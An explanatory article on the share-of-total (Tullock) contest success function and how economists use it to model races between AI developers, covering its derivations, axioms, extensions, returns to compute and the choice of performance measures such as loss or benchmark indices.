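# The share-of-total formula for the chance of winning a race between AI developers

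## What does the formula say?

The share-of-total formula defines each competitor's chance of winning a contest as its share of all competitors' combined performance. A competitor that accounts for half of the total therefore has a 50% chance of winning. Economists have used the formula since 1980 to study lobbying, patent races and other contests in which people spend resources to get ahead of one another. More recently, researchers have used it to model the race to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

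In a race between AI developers, a developer buys computing power (compute) to make its system stronger, which improves its chance of beating its rivals. Any model of the race needs a rule for how much that chance improves. Economists call such a rule a contest success function. It calculates each competitor's probability of winning from the efforts or performance of all competitors. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), which models how the price of compute affects developers' spending on safety, uses the share-of-total formula and calls it the "simple contest success function".

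Suppose that n developers compete for one prize. Write p_i for the performance of developer i, meaning the strength it brings to the race, and q_i for its chance of winning. Then

q_i = p_i / (p_1 + p_2 + ... + p_n)

If three developers, A, B and C, have performances of 50, 25 and 25, the total is 100, so A wins with probability 50/100, or 50 percent, and B and C with 25 percent each. Without C, the total would be 75, and the same performances would give A a two-thirds chance of winning and B a one-third chance.

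Performance has no fixed unit in the formula. It could stand for the quality of an AI system or the output of a research team, and in the model of the AI race it is whatever makes a developer competitive against its peers. The formula takes performance as its input and does not include investment, which is the compute or money a developer spends to produce that performance.

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the formula in his 1980 paper *Efficient Rent Seeking* (reprinted 2001). Rent-seeking is spending resources to capture wealth, typically through a political favour such as a monopoly or an import licence, without producing anything new. Tullock argued that the people chasing a favour need not use up its whole value between them, as other writers had mostly assumed. A definite rule for who wins makes it possible to calculate how much they spend. His general version raises each competitor's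 effort to a power, m, which sets how strongly a lead counts, and the share-of-total formula is the case where m = 1.

The formula can also be applied outside politics. *The theory of contests* (Corchón, 2007), a survey, begins with two parties whose chances of taking office equal their shares of total advertising, then goes on to lawsuits, wars, research grants and bids to host the Olympic Games.

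### Performance as lottery tickets

The formula works like a raffle. Each unit of performance counts as one ticket, and the winning ticket is drawn at random. A holds 50 of the 100 tickets, so it wins half the time. Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy (2020), in *That's the ticket*, point out that most people meet this rule in everyday life through raffles. They also mention a race that works the same way, the Great Norwich Duck Race, in which the organisers tip numbered rubber ducks into the River Wensum and the first duck past the finish line decides the winner. If the ducks all float equally well, someone who has paid for half of them has an even chance of winning.

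The raffle and the formula are mathematically identical, but people respond to them somewhat differently. Chowdhury and colleagues ran the same four-player contest both ways in the laboratory, and people who bought numbered tickets bid about a fifth less on average than people who first saw the rule as a formula.

Modellers often pair the formula with a winner-take-all prize, meaning that one competitor gets the whole prize and the others get nothing. This is compatible with a formula in which small differences in performance make only small differences in the chance of winning, so that performances of 51 and 49 give chances of 51 and 49 percent. "Winner-take-all" describes how the prize is paid out, and leaves open how much luck goes into choosing the winner. In the raffle, each person's chance before the draw rises gradually with the number of tickets they hold, even though only one person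 wins the car.

There is a harsher rule with the same kind of prize, under which the best performer wins for certain. At 51 to 49 the leader's chance would then be 100 percent, and a swing of two points between the rivals would reverse the result. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, keep this contest apart from the winner-take-all lottery, and the distinction matters for AI. Someone may be quite sure that the first developer to reach some threshold will take everything, and still doubt that today's strongest developer will be the one to reach it. The randomness in the formula stands for whatever performance leaves out, such as a research bet that happens to come off. (Whether AI is in fact winner-take-all is a separate, empirical matter.)

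### A chance of the prize, or a slice of it

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that the formula's result can be either a competitor's probability of victory or the proportion of the prize it wins. In the second case, the developers divide a market and luck plays no part. With the same numbers as before, A would take $5 billion of a $10 billion market, and B and C would take $2.5 billion each.

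These are very different worlds to live in, but for one sort of developer they lead to the same decisions. A risk-neutral competitor cares only about the average amount of money it can expect, and not about how widely the outcomes scatter around that average. Under the lottery, A receives $10 billion with probability one half and nothing otherwise, which averages $5 billion. Under the division it receives $5 billion for certain. In both cases its payoff, as it sees matters when it decides how much to spend, is

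q_i × (value of the prize) − (cost of its investment)

and since the expression is the same, so is the spending that maximises it. Results that economists derive for one reading therefore carry over to the other, provided that the competitors are risk-neutral. A developer that disliked risk would prefer the certain slice, and one that a single lost race could bankrupt would have good reason to.

People respond differently to a lottery for a prize and a proportional share of it. Cason and colleagues had subjects compete in pairs for 100 units of laboratory money, which were sometimes awarded by lottery and sometimes divided in proportion to performance. The theory predicted identical effort, but subjects put more effort into the lottery, and their earnings from it were lower and more unequal. They were partly motivated by a desire to win for its own sake, which the risk-neutral payoff leaves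 out. The heads of AI companies plausibly have that desire too.

### How the chances behave

Each developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by everyone's total performance, so the chances always add up to one. Under the formula, somebody therefore always wins, even if every system is feeble. If A, B and C have low performances of 2, 1 and 1, A still wins half the time, and B and C each win a quarter of the time.

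Many contests can end without a winner. In the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless cars over a 142-mile desert course, the best vehicle covered 7.32 miles and nobody won the prize. *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) uses this race as an example in its study of contests where a competitor must meet a minimum standard as well as beat the others. A modeller who thinks every current developer might fail to build the technology would need to add a similar condition to the formula.

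The chances depend only on relative performance, so the overall strength of the field makes no difference. Multiplying the performances of 50, 25 and 25 by ten leaves A's chance at 50 percent. The choice of units doesn't matter either, and an advance that doubled every developer's performance would not change any of the chances. The ratio of any two developers' chances equals the ratio of their performances, so A is twice as likely to win as B because it performs twice as well.

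Adding the same amount to every developer's performance, however, changes the chances. If each of the three developers gains 100 points, the performances become 150, 125 and 125, and A's chance falls from 50 percent to 37.5 percent. The scale therefore needs a zero that means no competitive strength at all. Money and compute have such a zero, but test scores often do not. If a modeller used raw test scores in the formula, the chances would depend partly on where the test's designers set zero.

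*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of competing AI laboratories, uses a different rule, in which each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning by a fixed factor. The odds depend on the gap in months, so moving every laboratory's date by the same amount does not change them.

The chances always add up to 100 percent, so one developer can gain only at the expense of the others. If B doubles its performance to 50 while A and C stay the same, the total rises to 125 and the chances become 40 percent for A, 40 for B and 20 for C. B gains 15 percentage points, 10 from A and 5 from C, so each rival loses a fifth of its previous chance even though its system is as good as before. For this reason, *Safety and performance with competing managers*, a companion blog post to the 2023 AI model, describes performance as a negative externality, the economists'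 term for a cost that one party's choice imposes on others.

A developer with zero performance has no chance of winning if any rival has even a little. If every developer has zero performance, the formula is undefined because it divides zero by zero. The usual convention in that case is to give each of the n developers a chance of 1/n.

The convention gives the formula a value when every developer's performance is zero, but the chances still jump at that point. With two developers at zero, each has a 50 percent chance. If one of them then acquires any performance at all, even a thousandth of a unit, its chance rises to 100 percent. No other convention would remove the jump. If performances of 50, 25 and 25 shrink toward zero in proportion, A's chance stays at 50 percent, but if they start at 10, 80 and 10, it stays at 10 percent, and no single value at zero can match both. Corchón notes that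 any rule in which only relative performance matters must have such a jump at zero, unless it gives the same chances whatever anyone does.

### Prize, disaster and equilibrium

To predict competitors' behaviour from their chances of winning, a model also needs a prize, which is the value of winning measured in the same units as the costs. Jensen and colleagues set the prize at 1, so that every cost in their model is a fraction of it, and give the losers 0. They also hold the prize fixed, so a stronger system raises its developer's chance of winning but doesn't increase the prize.

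Their model adds a second kind of outcome. A disaster, such as loss of control of an AI system, harms all competitors whoever wins: nobody collects the prize, and each developer i pays a cost d_i. If σ is the probability that no disaster happens, and is the same whoever wins, developer i expects

σ × q_i − (1 − σ) × d_i − (cost of its investment)

With a 90 percent chance of safety, an even chance of winning and a disaster cost of half the prize, the developer's expected payoff is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, minus whatever it has spent. Safety affects the payoff through σ but does not appear in the formula for q_i, so a careful developer and a reckless one with equal performance have equal chances of winning. Jensen and colleagues also consider a variant in which only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The market-share reading is harder to apply to that variant, because a divided market has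 no single winner whose precautions determine the risk.

How much each developer should spend depends on how much the others spend. Economists usually handle this with the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing only its own choice. The mathematician John Nash proposed the idea in 1950. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, each unit of performance costs 1, and there is no risk of disaster. If both choose a performance of 10, each expects 50 − 10 = 40. But if one goes up to 20, it wins two times in three and expects about 66.7 − 20 = 46.7, so 10 each is not an equilibrium. At 25 each, both expect 50 − 25 = 25. If one developer went up to 30, it would expect about 24.5. If it dropped to 20, it would expect about 24.4, and no other change does better than staying at 25. So 25 each is an equilibrium, even though both developers would be better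 off at 10 each.

It can never be an equilibrium for both developers to make zero effort, because either one could then raise its chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent with a tiny effort. Hirshleifer counted this as a crucial flaw in the formula and related ones, since real rivals do sometimes leave each other in peace.

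## Why should the chance of winning equal a share of the total?

The share formula is popular largely because it is easy to calculate with. Economists have also derived it from more basic assumptions, mainly in two ways. Some treat the race as a search for a discovery that comes at a random time, and calculate each competitor's chance of making it first. Others list the properties a reasonable rule should have and prove which formulas have all of them. Both derivations rely on conditions that an AI race may not meet.

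### The first to make a discovery

Suppose the first developer to achieve some breakthrough wins the prize. Nobody knows when the breakthrough will come, but a stronger developer is more likely to achieve it on any given day. Economists describe this with a hazard rate, which is a developer's chance of success per unit of time, given that it has not succeeded yet.

Suppose A, B and C have hazard rates of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 a year, in the same proportions as their performances of 50, 25 and 25. If the breakthrough comes on a particular day, A is twice as likely to have made it as either B or C, so the chance that A made it is one half. This is true whichever day the breakthrough comes, so A wins half the time, however long the race lasts.

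The rates do not have to be constant. Write developer i's rate at time t as p_i h(t), where h(t) is a time profile that all the developers share. It might rise as published research makes the problem easier, or drop during a shortage of chips. Let H(t) be the sum (the integral) of h from the start up to time t, and let P be the total p_1 + ... + p_n. If the developers succeed or fail independently of one another, the probability that nobody has succeeded by time t is e^(−P H(t)). Developer i wins at time t if nobody has succeeded before and it succeeds then. Adding this up over all times gives

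q_i = ∫ p_i h(t) e^(−P H(t)) dt, for t from 0 to infinity

Since h(t) dt is the change in H, we can substitute u = H(t):

q_i = p_i ∫ e^(−P u) du = p_i / P, for u from 0 to infinity

The formula does not contain the time profile, which could even be unknown. The developers' chances therefore do not depend on how hard the problem turns out to be, provided it is equally hard for all of them.

The final step requires H to grow without limit, so that somebody eventually succeeds. If the race stops at a deadline T, developer i's chance of winning is its share multiplied by the chance that anybody succeeds in time, 1 − e^(−P H(T)). With constant rates of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 and a five-year deadline, A wins about 43 percent of the time, B and C win about 22 percent each, and nobody wins about 14 percent of the time. Drugov and colleagues apply their analysis of minimum standards to a patent race of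 this kind, which Loury proposed in 1979.

Most of the literature uses constant rates. In *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), for example, a firm makes one lump-sum investment that sets its rate for the rest of the race, and its chance of being first is its share of the sum of all firms' rates. But the derivation only requires the rates to stay in proportion. If A is twice as likely as B to succeed today, it must also be twice as likely next year.

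Assuming that the laboratories' rates stay in proportion is restrictive. One laboratory may be scaling up a method that already works, while another is developing a new method that needs three years of groundwork before it can produce anything. Their rates would not stay in proportion, and a single number for each laboratory could not describe its prospects. *Distributional Competition* (2026) models winner-take-all patent races in which each firm chooses the whole probability distribution of its breakthrough time, including the chance that it never succeeds. Timing is then part of each firm's strategy, and rivals may choose different timing profiles.

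### What a head start does

A head start breaks the proportion in a simple way. Suppose that two developers have constant rates of 2 and 1 a year. If they begin together, the weaker one wins one time in three. Now let the weaker developer begin half a year earlier. It succeeds during those six months with probability 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 percent. If it doesn't, which happens 61 percent of the time, the rival joins and the weaker developer's chance is one third from then on, because with constant rates past failures have no effect on the future. Its total chance is

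0.39 + 0.61 × 1/3 ≈ 0.60

So the weaker developer wins about 60 percent of the time, even though its rival is twice as productive once both are working.

The half-year head start matters more in a faster race. At rates of 2 and 1 a year, a race in which both developers started at the same time would last four months on average, so six months alone is a large advantage. At rates of 0.2 and 0.1, the average race would last more than three years, and the same head start would raise the weaker developer's chance only from 33 to about 37 percent. Someone who expects the decisive breakthrough in AI to be many years off can therefore ignore a lead of a few months more safely than someone who expects it soon.

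Constant rates also leave out learning, since a developer that has worked for five years is no closer to success than one that began yesterday. (Models in which developers adjust their effort as the race goes on can drop this assumption.)

### The best of many ideas

The developer with the best product, rather than the earliest, can also win a race. *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1999) models a research tournament in which each firm's effort works like a number of draws from a pool of possible innovations, and the firm with the best draw wins the prize.

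Suppose that A tries 50 ideas and B and C try 25 each, and that all 100 ideas are equally promising beforehand. Each idea then has a 1 in 100 chance of being the best, so A has the best one half the time. To show this in general, let F(x) be the probability that a single draw has a quality of at most x, and f(x) the corresponding density. The best of z_i draws is below x only if all of them are, which has probability F(x)^(z_i). With Z draws in total,

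q_i = ∫ z_i F(x)^(Z−1) f(x) dx = z_i / Z

The result holds for any F. The ideas could be nearly identical in quality, or most could be worthless and one in a thousand brilliant. But the draws must be independent and all come from the same F. A laboratory whose researchers have better ideas on average would win more often than its share of the draws.

Fullerton and McAfee also consider firms that already hold an innovation when the tournament begins. The firm with the best existing design then has two ways to win: either one of its new draws is the best, or no new draw by anybody beats what it already has. If x is the quality of that design, the firm's chance is

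F(x)^Z + (z_i / Z) × (1 − F(x)^Z)

and every other firm's chance is its usual share multiplied by 1 − F(x)^Z. Suppose that B, with 25 of the 100 draws, already has a design that beats 99 percent of possible draws. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the 100 new ideas improves on it. B's chance of winning rises from 25 to about 52 percent, while A's falls from 50 to 32 and C's from 25 to 16.

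An existing design can even stop research altogether. Fullerton and McAfee prove that when all firms have the same costs, none of them does further research if F(x) is at least e^(−c/V), where c is the cost of a draw and V is the prize. If a draw costs one percent of the prize, research stops once the best design beats slightly more than 99 percent of possible draws, because another draw would then cost more than it is worth on average.

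### One game in three settings

Baye and Hoppe (2003) showed in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* that, under certain conditions, lobbying, searching for the best idea and racing to be first are strategically equivalent. This means the same choices lead to the same payoffs in each game, so a result about behaviour in one carries over to the others. This is why a formula that Tullock used for people seeking political favours can appear in a model of AI developers.

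Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya set out the conditions in *Contest Functions*, a survey of the field. In the tournament for the best idea, each firm chooses a whole number of trials, and the prize is the value of the winning idea, so it grows as the firms run more trials in total. If ideas are spread evenly in value between 0 and 1, the best of three is worth 0.75 on average and the best of nine is worth 0.9. The prize in the equivalent lobbying contest must grow in the same way. Baye and Hoppe also found a transformation of the distribution of ideas that makes the prize fixed, and Jensen and colleagues assume a fixed prize for AI.

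In the patent race, the difficulty is impatience. A prize that arrives later is worth less today, and if it loses value at a discount rate of r a year, a firm with rate p_i in a race for a prize v expects

v × p_i / (P + r) − (cost of its investment)

The discount rate is added to the denominator, just as another competitor's rate would be. With developers' rates of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 and a discount rate of 5 percent, A expects 44 percent of the prize's value instead of 50. If the developers' rates were ten times lower, A would expect 22 percent. The share formula is therefore a good approximation when the breakthrough is near compared with how long the developers are willing to wait, and the equivalence becomes exact as the discount rate r approaches zero. The equivalence also requires that a firm's rate rise no faster than in proportion to its spending, and that the prize not exceed n²/(n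 − 1) for n firms, which is 4 for two firms.

### How much luck the formula contains

The discovery race can also be described as a contest in which each developer's result is its performance multiplied by a random luck factor, and the best result wins. Jia and colleagues trace this approach to Hirshleifer and Riley, who derived the share formula for two competitors in 1992 by giving the luck factor an exponential distribution. That distribution does not produce the formula for three or more competitors. Jia proved in 2008 that the luck factor must then follow an inverse exponential distribution, meaning that one divided by the factor is exponential. In the discovery race, a developer's result is its speed (one divided by the time it takes), which equals its rate multiplied by a luck factor with this distribution.

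Under this distribution, the luck factor is at least seven times its median about one time in ten, and its average is infinite. A modeller who uses the share formula therefore assumes that luck this large is common in AI research. That seems reasonable for a hunt for a new idea, but less so for a contest to build the largest data centre.

Other assumptions about luck give other rules. If luck is added to performance instead of multiplying it, and follows a normal distribution, the chance of winning depends on the difference between two developers' performance before luck. Adding luck with an extreme value distribution gives the logistic form. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so some contests with multiplied luck can be rewritten as contests with added luck. Giebe and Gürtler (2026) show in *When is a contest "additive"?* that a contest is equivalent to one with added luck exactly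 when the rate at which effort can replace skill splits into one factor that depends only on effort and another that depends only on skill.

### Skaperdas's axioms

The other main derivation, in *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996), starts from a list of axioms, which are properties that a rule for the chance of winning might be expected to have. It doesn't involve discoveries or luck. In the axioms, q_i^M is developer i's chance of winning a smaller race among only the developers in some group M.

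1. The chances are probabilities. None is negative, and q_1 + ... + q_n = 1.
2. Performance helps the developer that has it and hurts its rivals. As p_i rises, q_i rises (unless it is already 1) and the other chances fall.
3. Only performance counts, and not who the developer is. If two developers swap performances, they swap chances: q_1(a, b, ...) = q_2(b, a, ...). Economists call this anonymity.
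4. A smaller race keeps the proportions of the larger one: q_i^M = q_i / (sum of q_j over the developers in M). This is known as consistency.
5. The chances in the smaller race depend only on the performances of the developers in it, so q_i^M does not change when an outsider becomes stronger or weaker.

Axioms 4 and 5 together mean that the odds between two developers depend only on those two. The proof relies mainly on this property, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

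To see why, suppose that the odds of A against B are 2 to 1 and the odds of B against C are 3 to 1. The odds of A against C must then be 6 to 1, because odds are ratios of chances. Now compare every developer with the same benchmark developer, and write f(p) for the odds that a developer with performance p has against it. The odds of i against j must be f(p_i) / f(p_j), and since the chances add up to one,

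q_i = f(p_i) / (f(p_1) + ... + f(p_n))

Economists call this the additive form. Axiom 2 makes f an increasing function, and axiom 3 makes it the same function for every developer. The argument needs at least three developers, because a race between two has no third party whose presence could matter.

A sixth axiom narrows down f. It says that multiplying everyone's performance by the same positive number λ leaves the chances alone:

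q_i(λp_1, ..., λp_n) = q_i(p_1, ..., p_n)

Doubling a developer's performance must then multiply f by the same factor whether the developer started out weak or strong. The only increasing functions with this property for every change of scale are powers, so f(p) is proportional to p^m, which gives the ratio form. If the chances instead stay the same when everyone gains an equal amount of performance, the result is the logistic form. *New contest success functions* (2014) describes a family of rules between the two, based on a mixture of these conditions.

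### Why the power should be one

Skaperdas's axioms do not require the exponent m to equal 1. With m = 2, performances of 50, 25 and 25 give chances of about 67, 17 and 17 percent, and that rule also satisfies all six axioms.

*Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2026) uses an additional axiom called no advantageous reallocation, which requires that if two developers transfer performance between themselves, everyone else's chances stay the same. Suppose B gives 10 points to C, so that the performances become 50, 15 and 35. Under the share formula, A still wins half the time. With m = 2, A's chance would fall from 67 to 63 percent, although neither A's performance nor the total has changed. Yu derives the share formula from this axiom and the requirement that an inactive developer be equivalent to an absent one.

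Mergers lead to the same conclusion, because m = 1, the share formula, is the only value at which developers can't raise their combined chance of winning by merging or splitting. Suppose that B and C merge into one developer with a performance of 50. Under the share formula, their combined chance stays at 50 percent. With m = 2 it would rise from 33 to 50 percent, so they would gain by merging. With m = 1/2 it would fall from 59 to 50 percent, so a single developer would gain by splitting into two.

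It is doubtful that this is realistic for AI. Two laboratories that pool their compute can train a larger model than either could alone, and if one large model is worth more than two small ones, a merger ought to raise their chances. One could keep the formula by saying that the merged laboratory has more performance than the sum of its parts. That is consistent, but it means the axiom is about performance, not chips or money.

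### When a third developer matters

The easiest way to check independence of irrelevant alternatives is to remove a developer. If A, B and C have performances of 50, 25 and 25 and C drops out, A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 67 percent and B's from 25 to 33 percent, so A is still twice as likely to win as B. C's 25 percentage points are divided between A and B in proportion to their existing chances.

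The discovery race works this way if the developers succeed independently, because C's departure does not change A's or B's rate. But suppose that B and C follow the same technical approach and A follows a different one. Only one approach can work, and each is equally likely to be the right one. If A's approach works, A wins. If the other works, B and C are equally likely to win. The chances are again 50, 25 and 25 percent.

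Now C drops out. A still wins only if its own approach works, so its chance stays at 50 percent. B, the developer most like C, gains all of C's chance and rises from 25 to 50 percent. The share formula cannot give the right chances in both races with one fixed set of performances, because A would have to be twice as strong as B in the first race and equally strong in the second.

Economists study races with this kind of overlap. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) models two firms that choose between a traditional method and an innovative one, and share a belief about how likely the innovative method is to be good. In *Inducing Variety* (Letina and Schmutzler), the best research approach is unknown, so a buyer who organises a contest benefits when the suppliers try different ones. A formula that includes only each competitor's strength cannot represent either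 effect.

Shared uncertainty doesn't make the formula wrong if it affects every developer equally. If A, B and C all followed the same approach and it might fail, the formula would still give the right chances in the cases where it succeeded. The formula goes wrong when only some developers share the uncertainty, as when several laboratories build on one openly published method while a rival pursues another. If one of those laboratories leaves the race, the formula gives too much of its chance to the rival.

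### Unequal developers

Anonymity is the easiest axiom to give up. Jia and colleagues report that Clark and Riis did so in 1998 and obtained a version of the ratio form in which each competitor has its own weight:

q_i = a_i p_i^m / (a_1 p_1^m + ... + a_n p_n^m)

In a lawsuit, the side telling the truth might get the extra weight. When m = 1, a weight of 2 has the same effect as doubling a developer's performance, so a modeller of an AI race can multiply each performance by its weight and then use the share formula. Rai and Sarin later extended the axioms to competitors that use several inputs, which suits developers that combine compute, data and researchers.

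Other extensions allow for a race without a winner by adding a constant to the denominator of the additive form. Jia and colleagues suggest thinking of this constant as the fixed effort of a competitor called Nature, and nobody gets the prize if Nature wins.

Yu allows a competitor to have some chance even if it makes no effort. The existing axioms ruled this out, and Yu cites the criticism that models with such head starts were ad hoc. Yu's replacement for the scale axiom looks at how much one competitor's activity reduces another's chance. C's entry into the race with A and B, for example, cuts A's chance from 67 to 50 percent, a loss of one quarter. Yu requires only that the ratio between two competitors' effects on each other stay the same when everyone's effort is multiplied by the same number. The result is

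q_i = (b_i + a_i p_i^m) / (sum of b_j + a_j p_j^m)

where b_i is the head start. It could stand for government backing or a large base of existing customers.

This kind of head start matters less as the race intensifies. If three competitors each have b = 1 and their efforts are 2, 1 and 0, the strongest has a 50 percent chance of winning. Doubling all the efforts raises that to 56 percent, and scaling them up further brings it closer to the 67 percent that the plain share formula gives. An existing design in Fullerton and McAfee's tournament also loses its value as everyone tries more ideas. A head start in time, however, matters more as the race intensifies. In the earlier example, multiplying both developers' rates by ten would raise the weaker one's chance from 60 to more than 99 percent, because it would almost certainly finish before its rival began. A modeller who wants to give one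 AI developer a lead therefore has to decide what the lead consists of before choosing a formula.

### Objections from the difference-form side

Some economists prefer rules in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between competitors' strengths. In *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016) see no obvious reason why the ratio form should govern most contests, from wars between states to sport. They think it would be unfair to dismiss the whole field for this reason, because many derivations now exist, but they want modellers to choose a rule that suits the contest.

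Cubel and Sanchez-Pages object mainly to the consistency axiom. It implies that a competitor with no chance of winning the full contest also has no chance against any single rival that does have one. This is false in sport, where a football team that will never win the league can still beat the teams above it. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages replace consistency with an axiom that the logarithm of the odds between two competitors facing each other alone equals the difference between their chances in the full contest. If A, B and C win the full contest with probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 percent, A would beat B alone about 56 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent under the share formula.

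The axiom has odd results of its own. Even a competitor almost certain to win the full contest would lose more than a quarter of the time to one with almost no chance of winning it, if the two met alone. The paper discusses a similar difficulty, in which a weak competitor does implausibly well against one of many strong ones. Its answer is that a competitor that weak would have no chance in the full contest under the paper's rule, so the axiom would not apply to it.

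The rule that follows from their axioms starts every competitor with an equal chance, then adds or subtracts according to how far its strength is above or below the average. In one version, strength is the logarithm of effort. Multiplying everyone's effort by the same number then changes nothing, as in the share formula, but a large enough lead makes victory certain. With two otherwise equal competitors and the simplest choice of scale, a developer with 2.72 times its rival's effort always wins, while the share formula gives the rival a 27 percent chance. Justifying the share formula therefore requires consistency as well as the assumption that only relative effort matters, so it depends on whether a race among many AI developers preserves the odds between any two of them.

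## How does extra investment change a developer's chance?

The share formula starts from performance, but what developers actually buy is compute and researchers' time. Predicting what a bigger budget does therefore takes a second rule, which turns investment into performance. Jensen and colleagues use a power law:

p_i = B_i X_i^β

Here X_i is the compute that developer i devotes to performance. Developers in the model also buy compute for safety, which does not raise their chance of winning. The returns exponent β is the percentage rise in performance from one percent more compute. Doubling compute doubles performance if β = 1, but doubling performance takes four times the compute if β = 0.5. B_i is the developer's productivity, which is higher for a laboratory whose better algorithms get more performance from the same compute.

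Putting this into the share formula gives

q_i = B_i X_i^β / (B_1 X_1^β + ... + B_n X_n^β)

As before, the ratio of two developers' chances is the ratio of their performances, so the odds between them are

q_i / q_j = (B_i / B_j) × (X_i / X_j)^β

If the three developers with performances of 50, 25 and 25 are equally productive, the investment A needs for its 50 percent chance of winning depends on β. When β = 0.5, A must invest four times as much in compute as B to perform twice as well, so it accounts for two-thirds of all the spending. When β = 2, A needs only 41 percent more compute than B, and it accounts for about 41 percent of all the spending.

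Multiplying every developer's investment by ten leaves the odds unchanged only if they all have the same exponent. Jensen and colleagues' model lets the exponents differ. If A's exponent is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, a tenfold rise in both budgets multiplies A's odds against B by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. A general rise in spending therefore favours the developer with the higher exponent.

### Why a leader gains less from the same increase

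Suppose that developer i invests one percent more. Its performance rises by β percent. The total rises too, but only by β × q_i percent, because developer i supplies only the fraction q_i of it. Its chance of winning is the first quantity divided by the second, so for small changes

(percentage change in q_i) / (percentage change in X_i) = β(1 − q_i)

Economists call the percentage change in a developer's chance divided by the percentage change in its investment an elasticity. With β = 1, one percent more investment raises a 10 percent chance by 0.9 percent of its value, but a 90 percent chance by only 0.1 percent. The leader's investment already makes up most of the total, so when it grows, the total grows almost as fast.

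Multiplying the elasticity by q_i gives β q_i(1 − q_i), which is roughly how many percentage points a developer's chance rises when it invests 1 percent more. This is largest when q_i is one half, so extra investment adds the most probability in a close race. With β = 1, doubling investment doubles a developer's odds, which raises its chance from 50 to 67 percent, from 90 to 95 percent, or from 10 to 18 percent.

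A rival's investment lowers a developer's chance by raising the same denominator. If developer j invests one percent more, every other developer's chance falls by β × q_j percent. The same percentage increase in investment therefore lowers rivals' chances more when it comes from a large developer than from a small one.

### How much does outspending a rival help?

The answer depends almost entirely on β. The table gives a developer's chance of winning against a single rival with the same productivity.

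| Returns exponent β | Chance when it outspends the rival 2 to 1 | Chance when it outspends the rival 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 67% | 91% |
| 2 | 80% | 99% |

The effect of extra investment depends on β. To have a two-in-three chance of beating its rival, a developer would have to spend about a million times as much as the rival at β = 0.05, but only 41 percent more at β = 2.

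*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (De Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls a contest "rich-rewarding" when β, the exponent on resources, is at least 1 and "poor-rewarding" when it is below 1. If β is 0.5 and one side has ten times the other's budget, the poorer side spends 9 percent of the total money and wins 24 percent of the time.

Decisiveness, the exponent m in the ratio form, has the same effect. Raising performance to the power m gives

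p_i^m = B_i^m X_i^(βm)

so investment enters only through the product of β and m. The share formula has m = 1, but if β = 2, budgets of 50, 25 and 25 give chances of 67, 17 and 17 percent, exactly what performances of 50, 25 and 25 give when m = 2. The word "simple" in "simple contest success function" describes the algebra. It leaves open whether money has a weak effect or an overwhelming one.

Much of the contest literature has only one exponent because it applies the formula directly to effort. Yu, for instance, calls the exponent in Tullock's version a discrimination parameter. In a model of AI developers, it helps to keep β and m separate, since one describes research and the other describes the race. But someone who knew only the budgets and the winners could estimate only the product βm. Estimating β and m separately requires measuring performance.

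### What can count as performance?

Besides a true zero, a measure of performance needs a scale on which "twice as much" means something. If one modeller measures performance as p and another as p², they will rank the developers identically but calculate different chances of winning. Choosing a measure therefore amounts to choosing a value for m.

One candidate is test loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is 2 in this example. Lower is better for both measures.

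In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed comparing developers by perplexity and published his company's figures. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's figures on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to solve problems and write code.

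Which model the formula favours can depend on whether performance is measured by loss or by benchmarks. According to a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and its reasoning model o3 had a higher loss of 0.902. Yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and GPT-4.5 scored 137. The formula therefore makes GPT-4.5 the slight favourite if performance is one divided by loss, but favours o3 if performance is the index score. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss of 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

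The gap also appears outside those two companies. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, later ones scored higher on the index by 6.9 points a year. That is about half (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent) of the rate at which the best such models improved overall, so measuring progress by loss would miss roughly half of it.

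The capability gained from a given drop in loss also changes over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. 机器之心 notes that the capability index did not speed up nearly as much.

Kaplan's other objections are to using loss as a basis for limits on AI development, but they also apply to using it in the formula. According to 机器之心, he argues that because customers don't pay for low loss, a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. He also expects a cap on loss to push laboratories toward smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning. Outsiders could then infer even less from loss about who is ahead.

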